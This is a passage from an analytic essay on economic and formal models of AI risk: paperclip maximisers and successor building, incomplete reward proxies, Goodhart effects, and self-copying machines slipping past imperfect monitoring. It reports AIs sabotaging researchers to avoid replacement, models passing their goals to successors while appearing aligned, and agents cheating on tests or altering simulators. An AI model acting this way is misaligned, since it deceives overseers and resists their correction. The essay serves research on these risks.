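The paperclip AI might also improve itself as a single system, with no independent specialist that could take its resources. Gans doubts that this removes the danger, because an AI that learns and reprograms itself may become a different entity. In the Digitopoly post, he suggests that the AI might worry about changing its own goals without realising it. Salib adds that the AI could not count on correcting such a mistake later, because it would then want to keep its new goals.

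Gans writes that his paper cannot answer whether an AI can commit its future self to its present goals, and he recommends the question to AI researchers and philosophers. If an AI can make that commitment, Proposition 2 applies instead of Proposition 3, and the AI takes everything whenever gaining power takes few enough resources. In his VoxEU column, *AI and the paperclip problem*, Gans concedes that Bostrom's apocalypse might follow if AIs can "just do it" instead of rewriting themselves.

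Computer scientists have made some progress on this question. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites formal models in which, under certain conditions, idealised agents keep their goals while modifying themselves. It also cites work on how an agent could justify trusting a successor that it can't fully simulate. It is still an open question whether the goals of systems based on language models would survive a long series of revisions.

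Some improvements, such as running on faster hardware, hardly affect an AI's goals. Salib accepts that this is relatively safe for the AI, but points out that it might have to build a semiconductor factory, which people could notice. He also suggests that a mind running at very high speed might develop new priorities. These objections apply more to an enormous increase in speed than to renting twice as many computers, which is inconspicuous and gives little reason to expect new goals.

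### Whether the AI would take the gamble

Gans thinks an AI that doubted its control over a successor would not take the chance of building one. He writes in the VoxEU column that creating a more powerful AI "would surely seem too risky", and in the Digitopoly post that the paperclip AI would have to be 100 per cent certain of keeping control.

Suppose that the AI can make a million paperclips safely or build a powerful successor. With probability *p* the successor has the right goal and makes 10²⁰ paperclips. Otherwise it makes none. An AI that values every paperclip equally will build the successor if

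p × 10²⁰ > 10⁶, or p > 10⁻¹⁴.

That is one chance in a hundred trillion. If the chance of success is one in a trillion, the successor makes 100 million paperclips on average, a hundred times as many as the safe option. This calculation is unnecessary in Proposition 3 because *p* is exactly zero when the specialist wants only power.

The answer changes if each extra paperclip is worth less as their number grows. The table gives the chance of success the AI would require under four objective functions, where *n* is the number of paperclips.

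| Value of *n* paperclips | Builds the successor if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|
| Proportional to n | 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Proportional to √n | 10⁻⁷ |
| Proportional to log(1 + n) | 0.3 |
| Rises up to one million, then stays constant | Never |

Gans's claim that the gamble is too risky fits an AI with one of the last two objective functions, but Bostrom's machine has the one in the first row.

However, an AI in the first row might still wait. Suppose its chance of building a loyal successor is 1 per cent now and would be 50 per cent after ten years of study. If people have a 5 per cent chance of shutting it down each year, it has about a 60 per cent chance of surviving the ten years. Waiting then gives it a 30 per cent chance of success, thirty times its chance if it goes ahead now. It would go ahead immediately only if the yearly risk of shutdown were above roughly a third. Gans's deterrent would be weakest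 for an AI whose owner was about to replace it, because that AI would have almost nothing to lose.

### A pause at human level

Salib also predicts a delay, based on the order in which AIs acquire three abilities: improving themselves, recognising the risk from a misaligned successor, and aligning that successor. In three of the six possible orders, the AI recognises the risk before it can align a successor, so at some point it stops to work on alignment. In the other three, it learns alignment first and never has a reason to stop.

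Salib thinks an AI would most likely become able to recognise the risk first, then to improve itself, and then to solve alignment. Most people can understand why a powerful machine with the wrong goals is dangerous, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. An AI that can deliberately improve itself must also already know that it has goals and that a better system might pursue them in unexpected ways, which is most of what it needs to see the danger. And if alignment is easier than self-improvement, people will probably solve it soon, since they can already improve AI.

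Salib therefore predicts that progress will level off when AIs reach roughly human ability, "at least if the AIs have any say". But people can keep improving AI whatever the AIs prefer. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) model the feedback that occurs when better AI speeds up AI research. Roughly, if a 10 per cent improvement leads to a further 4 per cent, and that to 1.6 per cent, the process dies out. If each improvement leads to a larger one, progress accelerates. They estimate that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration by itself, though it seems to be strengthening. A slowdown in their model comes from the difficulty of research, so it would not show whether AIs were reluctant to build more powerful ones.

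Salib suggests that reluctant AIs might also corrupt data or plant bugs to prevent human researchers from building something stronger, and that a few self-improving systems could cooperate more easily than rival laboratories do, perhaps by showing each other their code. They would have an additional motive, because people tend to stop running obsolete models. Salib presents this as a possible protection against superintelligence, but it would also mean that AIs had begun to sabotage their makers to survive. Gans sees the greater risk in a person who deliberately builds an AI to acquire power.

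### Systems that train and design other models

AI systems can already train other models. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested them on post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. Each AI agent had ten hours on one high-end chip to improve a small model's score on a chosen test, without human help. The best agent averaged 23.2 per cent, compared with 7.5 per cent for the raw models and 51.1 per cent for the developers' own finished versions. On narrow tasks, agents sometimes beat the developers. One raised a small Google model to 89 per cent on a test of using software tools, while Google's own version scored 67 per cent. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) reports that several later systems have improved on these March results.

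These results give A1 only limited support. The agents did best when they trained a model for one narrow purpose, as Gans's specialists would suggest, but the agents were general systems that searched for data, wrote code and fixed their own errors. RSI-Dojo goes further towards an integrated AI, because it aims to train the skill of post-training directly into a model. The agents' willingness to do the work doesn't count against Gans or Salib either. The models they trained were far weaker than the agents, so the strength condition failed and there was no control problem to fear. Some agents did cheat, by training on the test questions or by submitting a finished model they had downloaded.

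Safety researchers also test whether models would secretly pass on their own goals to a successor. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) includes a question about this drawn from the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*. The misaligned answer is to give the successor the model's own values while making the successor look aligned to evaluators.

Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, examined such choices in five openly available models. They trained versions of each on short dialogues about what the model's "I" refers to. They taught one version that "I" meant its objective, so any system with the same objective was also itself. The dialogues contained no preferences about successors.

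Hao and Ho then described a situation in which the model had developed a much more capable successor and would soon retire. The original models chose to have the successor follow the human operator in 96 per cent of responses, compared with 46 per cent for the versions that identified with their objective. In another 44 per cent, these versions made the successor their own continuation, and in 10 per cent they had it put their instructions above the operator's. In a separate scenario, where the model was the last holder of its objective, they passed on the objective 98 per cent of the time.

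These choices fit the copying objection, since a model that identifies with its goal may accept replacement by a stronger system that shares it. They are weaker evidence about the gamble, because the models answered multiple-choice questions about imaginary situations in which whichever design they chose was certain to work. The models also had no option to leave the successor unbuilt. An experiment to test Gans's argument would need to offer that option and state a chance that the successor would have the wrong goal.

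## Machines that maximise an incomplete list of what people want

A paperclip AI pursues something that people hardly need. Designers are more likely to make the smaller mistake of giving a machine a list of things people do want but leaving something out. King Midas made this mistake when he wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, and he starved because his food did too. Economists have long studied such omissions in contracts, and a more recent theorem shows when a single omission is enough to cause disaster.

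### Why every list is incomplete

A complete contract would specify what the agent receives for every action in every circumstance. People almost never write one. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of an order for 100 pounds of peas, due next Tuesday, for 200 dollars. This seemingly complete order leaves out that the buyer doesn't intend to pay for rotten peas and that neither side expects a delivery if a hurricane has destroyed the crop.

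Contracts have gaps for several reasons, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find a parallel for most of them in reward functions, the formulas that score a machine's behaviour. People can't foresee every circumstance, and writing terms for the ones they do foresee takes effort. Some terms are useless because no court could check whether anyone had kept them, just as some goals are beyond any known training method. People also leave gaps on purpose and renegotiate when they know more, much as designers plan to revise a reward function after testing it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". In one well-known case, OpenAI rewarded an AI for the points it earned in a boat-racing game. The AI learned to score highly by circling around the targets and never finished the race.

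People manage with incomplete contracts because law and custom fill the gaps. Suppose a contract pays a worker for each box she carries across a room, and a vase is in her path. The contract doesn't mention the vase, but she walks around it because otherwise she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. Lawyers call such unwritten obligations implied terms. A robot that earns a reward for each box and loses nothing for the vase will knock it over.

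Adding a rule about vases would not solve the problem. If the boxes hold urgent medical equipment, the vase no longer matters, unless it is sacred to the patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore conjecture that an aligned AI must be able to consult the norms of the society around it, as the worker does. Today's language models are trained on enough human writing to explain why one should avoid the vase. But a machine that can explain a norm can still give it no weight if its reward depends only on boxes.

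### Why a bonus can be worse than a flat fee

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, showed that rewarding only measurable things can be worse than rewarding nothing. They discuss proposals to pay teachers according to test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

In their formal example, a homeowner hires a contractor who divides attention between speed and care. The homeowner can measure only speed, but a job done without any care is worthless. The contractor is happy to work up to a certain number of hours and needs extra pay to do more.

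Suppose the contractor is happy to work eight hours, and the job's value is the hours spent on care multiplied by the hours spent on speed. On a flat fee, the contractor doesn't mind how the time is divided, so he follows the homeowner's wishes and spends four hours on each, for a value of 16. If the homeowner adds a bonus for speed, an hour of care is still as tiring as an hour of speed but earns nothing extra, so the contractor stops taking care. Even if the bonus gets the contractor to work ten hours, the value is 10 × 0 = 0. This is true of a bonus of any size, so the best contract pays a flat fee.

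This result is so stark because an hour spent on either task makes further work on both equally more tiring. If teaching basic skills made it easier to teach creative thinking, a bonus for test scores would be more attractive. Still, Holmstrom and Milgrom found that the theory fits how many firms pay people. Fast-food franchisees, who benefit when their restaurant gains value, kept at least 90 per cent of its sales revenue. Managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically received no bonus for sales or profit. Such a bonus might have led them to neglect the restaurant's long-term value.

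Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this to self-driving cars. Designers may do better to reward speed less than they could, so that the weaker and less reliable rewards for cooperating with other drivers still affect how the car drives. But a flat fee has no exact counterpart for a machine that only maximises reward. The contractor does useful work and accepts direction without a bonus, whereas a constant reward gives such a machine no reason to prefer one behaviour to another.

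An AI that learns by imitating people is more like the contractor on a flat fee, because its training scores its actions and not their results. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) call this a deontological objective, and call one that scores only outcomes consequentialist. They argue that the promise of superintelligence depends on consequentialist objectives. A designer who doesn't know how to cure cancer can't show a machine what to imitate, but can reward it for a cure.

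Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend splitting jobs, so that one worker does the measurable tasks for a bonus and another does the rest for a salary. This works when the tasks compete only for a worker's attention. If they also compete for money, land or energy, the worker with the bonus has a reason to take these resources from the salaried worker.

### The theorem on omitted attributes

The model in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), is about competition of this kind. It has five parts:

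- People care about L attributes of the world, such as health, leisure and clean air. Their utility U rises with each attribute.
- A resource constraint, C ≤ 0, limits which states of the world are possible. C also rises with each attribute, so once people have reached the limit, more of one attribute means less of another.
- Each attribute has a floor, b, below which it can't fall.
- The designer gives the machine a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want. It depends on only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L.
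- The machine changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as it can go, or increases it without end.

According to Theorem 1, if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor. Suppose the designer omitted clean air, and its level was still above the floor. The machine could use up a little more clean air and put the freed resources into something on its list. This would raise its proxy, so the state could not have been final.

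The floor might be comfortable, so this is not yet a disaster. Theorem 2 gives the conditions for one. Choose any level of welfare, however low. A machine that keeps optimising an incomplete proxy will eventually bring welfare down to that level if two conditions hold:

- For every level of welfare, the set of possible states that reach it is compact. Roughly, this means that anyone who changes the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than that level.
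- At least one omitted attribute has a low enough floor.

The result holds whichever attributes the designer chooses and however the machine searches. Compactness is also necessary for a guarantee this general. Without compactness, the machine can raise some incomplete proxy as far as possible while welfare keeps returning to an acceptable level.

Suppose there are only two goods, *a* and *b*, which share ten units of resources, so *a* + *b* = 10. Welfare is ln *a* + ln *b*, but the machine's proxy is *a* alone. People start with 1 unit of *a* and 9 of *b*. The last column shows 1/*a* − 1/*b*, the rate at which welfare changes as the machine moves resources from *b* to *a*.

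| *a* | *b* | Welfare | Change in welfare per unit moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2.20 | +0.89 |
| 3 | 7 | 3.04 | +0.19 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 | 0 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 | −0.89 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 | −9.9 |
| 9.999 | 0.001 | −4.61 | about −1,000 |

Welfare rises at first because people have plenty of *b* and little *a*, so the machine's shift of resources from *b* to *a* happens to help them. After (5, 5), each further unit of *a* is worth less to people than the unit of *b* they lose. The last step in the table moves less than a tenth of a unit but reduces welfare by more than all the earlier gains combined. Meanwhile, the proxy, which measures only *a*, rises steadily from 1 to 9.999.

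Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe this using an attribute's sensitivity, which is the extra utility from a little more of the attribute divided by the amount of the constraint that addition uses up. Here the sensitivities are 1/*a* and 1/*b*. Collapse is typical when sensitivity falls towards zero as an attribute grows, either because people value each addition less or because each addition takes more resources. The example also meets the compactness condition. For instance, welfare of at least 2 is possible only if *a* is between about 0.8 and 9.2.

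Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the example of a system that recommends online content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but includes only revenue and engagement in the proxy that the system maximises. Utility is the sum of the four attributes, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, which gives a utility of 16. As the system raises revenue and engagement equally, utility climbs to 20, where all four attributes equal 5. If no attribute can go below zero, utility then falls to about 14, which is worse than at the start but not catastrophic. At that point, revenue and engagement are near 7.1, and diversity and well-being are at zero.

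### Cases in which an omission does little harm

The mild ending in this case comes from the floor at zero. In the example with two goods, if *b* cannot fall below 1, the machine stops at (9, 1), where welfare is 2.20, the same as at the start. With a floor of 2, welfare ends at 2.77. Theorem 1 still holds, since *b* ends at its floor, but the second condition of Theorem 2 fails. A floor set by law protects people only if someone can enforce it, and in Gans's jungle economy that depends on who is stronger.

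The omitted good may also be a by-product of the measured one, just as farmers who keep sheep for wool also get meat. Suppose each unit of *a* also yields 0.2 units of *b* without using extra resources. The machine then puts all ten units of resources into *a*, which leaves people with 2 units of *b* and a welfare of 3.00, compared with a possible maximum of 3.44. People would lose this *b* if the machine found a way to turn it into more *a*.

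Sometimes the machine can't convert one good into the other. If five of the ten units of resources can produce only *a* and the other five only *b*, the machine makes 5 units of *a* and has no use for the rest, so welfare stays at its maximum of 3.22. The wheat field that was useless to Gans's paperclip AI is a similar case. Research could again remove the protection by making more resources convertible.

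The remaining exception depends on people's preferences rather than on the machine. If welfare were *a* + *b*, every division of the ten units would be equally good, and the machine could do no harm by omitting *b*. Compactness fails here because people would accept any loss of *b* in return for an equal gain in *a*. They might accept such a trade between two brands of tea, but not between food and air.

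These exceptions help explain why so many incomplete objectives are harmless in practice. A thermostat leaves out nearly everything people value, but it can't convert any of those things into a steadier temperature. More capable machines can convert more of what people value into progress on their objectives, so experience with weak machines is a poor guide to strong ones.

### Objectives that are almost right

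The theorem covers only proxies that ignore some attributes. Neth reviewed the result in 2026 and found it insightful, but objected that a proxy could respond to everything people care about and still be cruder than their real preferences. Such a proxy might still fail because of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example in which an AI chooses between three answers, whose true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. Its reward gives 60 per cent of the weight to quality and 40 per cent to an irrelevant feature, on which the answers score 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0. The total rewards are therefore 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so an AI that maximises the reward gives the worst answer every time. The reward still looks like a good measure of quality as long as the worst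 answer is rare, because higher rewards then go with higher quality on average.

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, asked how accurate an AI's objective has to be. In their simplest model, the world has a finite number of states, people assign each one a value between 0 and 1, and training guarantees that the AI agrees with them about all but a small share of the states. If people consider no state perfect, a single error can produce the worst outcome.

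Their example is a railway junction with two switches, which give four possible settings. People value these at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where 0 is a collision. The AI has the correct values for the three safe settings but values the collision at 1, so it chooses the collision. A junction with 30 switches would have about a billion settings, and an error in the value of just one could also lead to a collision. If people consider some settings perfect, it takes more errors to cause a disaster. With a thousand perfect settings, the AI would have to undervalue all of them and overvalue a disastrous one.

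Cross and colleagues also respond to Neth's objection by identifying a condition under which a catastrophic proxy exists even though it depends on every attribute. But these theorems establish only that a catastrophic objective could pass the designers' test, not how likely training is to produce one. More generally, a maximiser selects the setting it has overvalued, which an AI choosing at random would hardly ever reach.

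Marklund and colleagues tried to calculate how much designers would have to tell a machine to make a fixed objective safe. In the simplest version of their model, every outcome is either safe or unsafe, and the machine may find that any given outcome is out of reach. The designer therefore has to identify many safe outcomes, as a kind of contingency plan. The minimum amount of information is

(1/p) × D(v‖q),

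where *p* is the chance that a given outcome is attainable, *q* is the share of outcomes that are safe, *v* is the chance of safety that the designer demands, and D measures in bits how far *v* is from *q*.

Suppose one outcome in a million is safe, any given outcome has a one-in-a-billion chance of being attainable, and the designer demands a 50 per cent chance of safety. D is then about 9 bits, and the minimum is 9 billion bits, or roughly a gigabyte, which would fit on a phone. Marklund and colleagues reach far larger numbers because they consider a software agent for which describing a single outcome, with all its future logs and messages, might take terabytes. A plan with millions of such outcomes would be impossible to write.

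Whether the bound is prohibitive therefore depends on how finely one has to describe the world and how much a machine can generalise. The main theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, although a person who dislikes one blackout presumably dislikes them all. A second theorem assumes that a machine generalises perfectly within groups of similar outcomes. Marklund and colleagues argue that the number of groups would still be enormous, but they leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to future work.

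They also describe a possible failure of this kind, in which a utility company rewards a software agent for reducing power cuts and for passing safety tests in a simulator. Most power cuts occur because sensors trigger protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds. It then alters the simulator so that it still passes the safety tests, much as current coding agents sometimes alter the tests they have to pass. The company could forbid both tricks once it knew about them, but it could not list every trick in advance.

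### Holding things fixed and updating the objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two ways to make an incomplete objective safe. One is to forbid the machine to change anything that is not on its list, so that any increase in the proxy is a true gain. If people have 1 unit of *a*, 5 of *b* and 4 units of unused resources, the machine turns the unused resources into *a* and raises welfare from 1.61 to 3.22.

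However, the rule can also block changes that people want. If people have 1 unit of *a* and 9 of *b*, with nothing unused, the machine can do nothing, even though people would gladly give up some *b* for more *a*. The bigger problem is that the machine would have to know which attributes to leave alone, and the designer has already failed to list them. Penalising every change to the world doesn't solve this either, because it would also penalise moving boxes.

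The other remedy is for people to review the state of the world at fixed intervals and either give the machine a new proxy or switch it off. In the worst case this achieves nothing, because the machine might destroy a vast amount of *b* for a tiny gain in *a* before the next review. The only guaranteed protection is therefore to switch it off at once.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient machine, which reduces omitted attributes only when doing so increases those on its list. If people list the attributes with the highest sensitivity, those they currently care most about increasing, and the machine moves slowly enough between reviews, each round leaves people better off.

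In the example with two goods, people start at (1, 9) and tell the machine to increase *a*. If it moves 2 units between reviews, they see (3, 7) and then (5, 5), where welfare is at its maximum, and they switch it off. If it moves 8.9 units before the first review, they end up at (9.9, 0.1). A faster machine needs more frequent reviews. People must also notice how much *b* is left, which is hard if they omitted *b* because they couldn't measure it. And the machine must accept the new objective, which a paperclip AI would resist.

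Combining the two remedies can produce the best possible outcome. Suppose three goods share 12 units of resources, people have 2, 4 and 6 units of them, and welfare is again the sum of the logarithms. People list the scarcest and the most plentiful good and freeze the other. The machine evens out the two listed goods, leaving people with 4 units of each of the three goods, the best division. With more goods, people would repeat the process. But this approach needs a machine that leaves unlisted attributes alone and accepts regular updates.

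### Limiting how hard the machine optimises

In the example with two goods, the machine does no harm if it stops at (5, 5). Marklund and colleagues prove a general result of this kind, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Under mild conditions, even if designers can convey very little about what people want, optimising some proxy to some limited degree does better than acting without any information. Developers already limit optimisation when they keep a language model close to its original version during further training, or stop the training early.

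The theorem doesn't give the right amount of optimisation. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and they call for a limit on the optimisation of general-purpose AI. The example supports their argument, since *a* keeps rising smoothly as welfare starts to fall. Their further claim, that severe divergence is plausibly the default, has weaker support. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that stronger optimisation does not always leave people with less of what they want, because the effect depends on the measure, the environment and the choices open to the machine.

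Cross and colleagues favour designs such as the quantiliser, which picks at random from the few per cent of actions it ranks highest instead of always taking the top one. Suppose one action in a billion is catastrophic and the machine wrongly ranks it first. A maximiser would be certain to take it, while a quantiliser picking from the top 1 per cent would have a one in ten million chance of doing so. Over ten million such decisions, however, the quantiliser would still have about a 63 per cent chance of taking the catastrophic action at least once.

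Some economists want to apply limits to the whole economy. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) extend the paperclip argument to countries that pursue endless growth in gross domestic product (GDP). They argue that AI developed in such an economy would learn to pursue growth too, and that a superintelligent version might treat people as resources for its own expansion. They draw on post-growth economics, which rejects GDP growth as a goal for rich countries.

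They first propose replacing optimising with satisficing, which they define as meeting several thresholds at once without pushing any single objective to the extreme. A surplus on one threshold can't make up for a shortfall on another. As a set of thresholds, they suggest the economist Kate Raworth's "Doughnut", a diagram whose inner ring marks the minimum that people need and whose outer ring marks environmental limits.

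Satisficing lowers welfare only slightly in the example. A machine that must provide at least 4 units of each good ends up somewhere between (4, 6) and (6, 4), where welfare is at least 3.18 out of a possible 3.22. However, the thresholds don't protect a good that is missing from the list. That good is in less danger than it would be with a maximising machine, because a satisficing machine has less use for extra resources once it has met its thresholds. But it could keep using resources to make more certain that it had met them, like Bostrom's machine with its 32 paperclips.

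O'Neill and colleagues also propose caps on resources, such as limits on data centres' energy use and computing budgets. Unlike the other remedies, a cap can protect things nobody thought to list. If the machine may use only five of the ten units, people keep five units of *b* even if its designers never considered *b*. As an alternative, they suggest Pigouvian taxes, which charge users for the harm they do to others. A tax would influence a firm that considers its costs, but not a machine that maximises only *a* and can always pay.

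O'Neill and colleagues offer no formal model of these remedies, and the weakest step in their argument is the inference from the economy's goal to the machine's goal. Firms train AI to please customers and pass tests, not to raise GDP, and a government that had stopped pursuing growth could still give a machine an incomplete objective. The case for caps doesn't depend on that inference, but a cap must cover every resource the machine could use instead, because a limit on electricity alone would not stop it from taking land.

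## Competitive markets in which machines produce more machines

In the models discussed so far, a harmful objective comes from the machine's designer. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) describes how such an objective could spread without anyone choosing it. In its model economy, machines help to make new machines, small errors arise in their software, and the versions that copy themselves most become the most common. Unlike Gans's paperclip AI, which foresees the danger of a powerful successor, these machines do not plan. Ely and Szentes conclude that ordinary market prices can contain the harmful versions only if buyers understand the software perfectly. Ely also lectured on the model at Oxford in the Global Priorities Institute's *Atkinson Memorial Lecture 2025* (2025).

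### An economy of hardware and electricity

The economy has three goods: hardware, electricity and a consumption good that stands for everything people enjoy. From H units of hardware and E units of electricity, firms get F(H, E) units of output, which can become either new hardware or consumption. Natural resources limit electricity to one unit in total. Hardware wears out after one period, so firms must replace all H units, and people consume what is left:

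C = F(H, 1) − H.

Suppose that F(H, E) = 4HE/(H + E), so that with all the electricity in use, output is 4H/(H + 1).

| Hardware | Total output | Consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.67 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 |

The efficient amount of hardware is 1. Below that, an extra unit adds more output than it takes to replace, and above it the reverse is true. At 3 units, the economy produces half as much again as at the efficient point, but it needs all of that output to replace its hardware. (The example relaxes one technical assumption of the paper, an Inada condition, which would make the marginal product of the very first bit of hardware infinite. Here it is 4. The paper's separate assumption that a single machine can produce only so much already conflicts with that condition.)

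Each firm runs one unit of hardware and decides how much electricity to give it, while the software decides how to divide the output between new machines and consumption goods. Ely and Szentes describe an AI by a single number, *h*, which is how many new machines it makes before it makes any consumption good. Each new machine is loaded with a copy of the AI's software. If the AI's output is less than *h*, it makes only machines.

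In the efficient economy, each machine gets one unit of electricity and produces 2 units of output. The ideal AI has h = 1, so it replaces itself and makes one unit of consumption. Its owner pays 1 for the machine and 1 for the electricity, sells the copy and the consumption good for 1 each, and breaks even. An AI with h = 1.5 makes three copies for every two machines, leaving only half a unit of consumption per machine. An AI with h = 4, the most a machine in this example could produce, is a paperclip AI whose paperclips are copies of itself.

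Ely and Szentes look for a competitive (Walrasian) equilibrium, in which every market clears at prices that buyers and sellers take as given. They then test whether it is evolutionarily stable by adding a few slightly different machines, too few to affect prices, and counting their descendants. The equilibrium is stable if these deviants cannot spread. Ordinary machines replace themselves one for one, so deviants spread if they average more than one surviving copy each.

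### Buyers who understand the software

In the first case, buyers can tell exactly which AI a machine contains, so each type has its own price. Every competitive equilibrium is then efficient. Whether it is also stable depends on what buyers would pay for a deviant if one appeared.

Suppose a deviant with h = 1.5 sold for 1, the same as a normal machine. Its owner would earn 1.5 from copies and 0.5 from consumption, which covers the costs of 2. The owner would run it at full power, and the number of deviants would multiply by 1.5 each generation.

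If the copies sell for nothing, the owner earns only 0.5 from consumption but pays 1 for electricity, so it is cheaper to leave the machine unplugged. The same is true even of a deviant with h = 1.01, which would earn 0.99 from consumption. Low prices thus make self-promoting machines unprofitable to run, and Theorem 1 states that efficient and stable equilibria exist.

Transparency alone does not guarantee those low prices. A machine is worth 0 if its copies are worth 0 and 1 if its copies are worth 1, so either price can sustain itself. Only the lower price keeps deviant machines from spreading.

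### Buyers who cannot tell machines apart

When buyers know nothing about the software, every machine sells for the same price and gets the same electricity. A deviant with h = 1.5 again makes 1.5 copies, but now nobody can identify it. At that rate, deviants would multiply a millionfold in about 34 generations.

Theorem 2 states that the only stable equilibrium has no consumption. In the example, the economy has 3 machines' worth of hardware, and each machine gets a third of a unit of electricity. With that it produces one unit of output, which goes entirely into a copy. No other type of machine can spread, because even one that puts all its output into copying itself can make only one copy. A machine that left a tenth of its output for people would make 0.9 copies, and after 44 generations its type would fall to less than a hundredth of its original number.

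In this catastrophe, people still own all the electricity and all the firms, and can unplug any machine they like. But machines and electricity both have a price of zero, and there is no consumption good to buy.

### Why small deviations escape monitoring

Ely and Szentes think a third case is the most realistic. In that case, before buying a machine, people see a record of how many copies its maker produced, which equals the true number plus a random error between −*a* and *a*.

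Suppose a = 0.1. In the efficient equilibrium every machine makes one copy, so records fall between 0.9 and 1.1. Buyers pay the same price for any machine in this range, because they know that normal machines produce all such records. A deviant is exposed only if its record exceeds 1.1. Even if people destroy all of its copies whenever that happens, its average number of surviving copies is

h × G(1 + a − h),

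where G(x) is the probability that the error is *x* or less.

An AI with h = 1.01 is exposed if the error is above 0.09. Under triangular noise, where small errors are the most common and those near the limits are very rare, this happens with a probability of 0.5 per cent. The deviant's growth factor is therefore 1.01 × 0.995, or about 1.005 per generation. This slow growth compounds to roughly 140-fold over 1,000 generations.

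Halving a small deviation halves its advantage in copying but cuts the risk of exposure to a quarter, so the advantage outweighs the risk when the deviation is small enough. According to Theorem 3, this holds for any imperfect monitoring, however precise, and the only stable equilibrium is again the one in which machines make only machines.

More precise monitoring slows the spread of deviants. With a = 0.1, the fastest-spreading deviant has an *h* of about 1.01. If the errors are ten times smaller, and people still destroy whatever they catch, the fastest deviant grows by only 0.005 per cent per generation and would need about 100,000 generations to grow 140-fold. The theorem concerns where the economy can finally settle, so it applies equally to a threat that takes a decade and one that takes longer than civilisation has existed.

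### The shape of the errors

The result also depends on how the noise is distributed. If the noise is uniform between −0.1 and 0.1, the deviant with h = 1.01 has a 5 per cent risk of exposure. Its growth factor is then 1.01 × 0.95, or about 0.96, so it dies out.

| Copies made (*h*) | Exposed, triangular noise | Growth factor | Exposed, uniform noise | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.005 | 0.125% | 1.004 | 2.5% | 0.980 |
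| 1.01 | 0.5% | 1.005 | 5% | 0.960 |
| 1.02 | 2% | 0.9996 | 10% | 0.918 |
| 1.05 | 12.5% | 0.919 | 25% | 0.788 |

Under uniform noise, halving the deviation only halves the risk of detection, so deviating less gives no advantage against the monitors. As long as *a* is below 0.5, the growth factor is below 1 for every *h* above 1.

The difference lies in the noise density, which measures how concentrated the errors are around each value. Ely and Szentes differentiate the formula to get

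G(1 + a − h) − h × g(1 + a − h),

where g is the density, and argue that as *h* approaches 1 the second term goes to zero "by the continuity of g". That requires a density that vanishes at the edge of its range, as the triangular one does. The uniform density is 5 right up to the edge and then drops to zero. Strictly, the proof would survive any edge density below 1, but for uniform noise the density rises as monitoring becomes more precise.

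Failing this test does not prove that the efficient economy is stable, because the formula gives only a minimum for the deviants' growth. But if buyers scrap every machine with a record outside the normal range, the formula is exact and the deviants disappear. The claim that even the slightest lack of transparency leads to catastrophe is therefore too strong. It holds when larger errors become gradually rarer, which is perhaps the more common case in real measurement, but not when errors never exceed a fixed size.

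If errors follow a bell curve, they have no limit, so a normal machine could have any record. Buyers would then pay full price even for a machine whose maker had put its entire output into copies. If errors were typically about 0.04, that machine's record of 2 would be 25 times the typical error above normal. Buyers in the model would still attribute it to chance, because in equilibrium they are certain that deviants do not exist. A real buyer who thought that one machine in a million might be faulty would conclude that this was one of them. Bell-curve noise therefore makes monitoring useless only because the model's buyers never revise their certainty.

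### Prices, repairs and contracts

The stability test also holds prices fixed, which is reasonable only while deviants are rare. Ely and Szentes show that a few deviants can start to spread in the efficient economy and that none can in the catastrophic one. They do not trace how an economy would move from one to the other, and an economy that stops being efficient need not become catastrophic.

At first, nobody has a reason to object to the deviants. An AI with h = 1.01 makes 1.01 machines and 0.99 units of consumption, which sell for the usual total of 2 when both goods are priced at 1. But as deviants multiply, their extra machines should push down the price of machines. Suppose it falls to 0.9 and electricity still costs 1. A normal machine still breaks even, because its owner buys it and sells its copy at the same price. A deviant with h = 1.01 loses 0.001, and one with h = 1.5 loses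 0.05. Owners therefore have a reason to avoid deviants, but it is weakest for the small deviations that monitoring is most likely to miss.

The model also assumes that people cannot modify the software. If they could, an owner might wipe each new machine and install the standard AI, which would end every deviant line after one generation. But while machines sell for 1, a repaired machine earns no more than a deviant one, so an owner would skip the repair if it cost anything. The model has no government that could require the repair.

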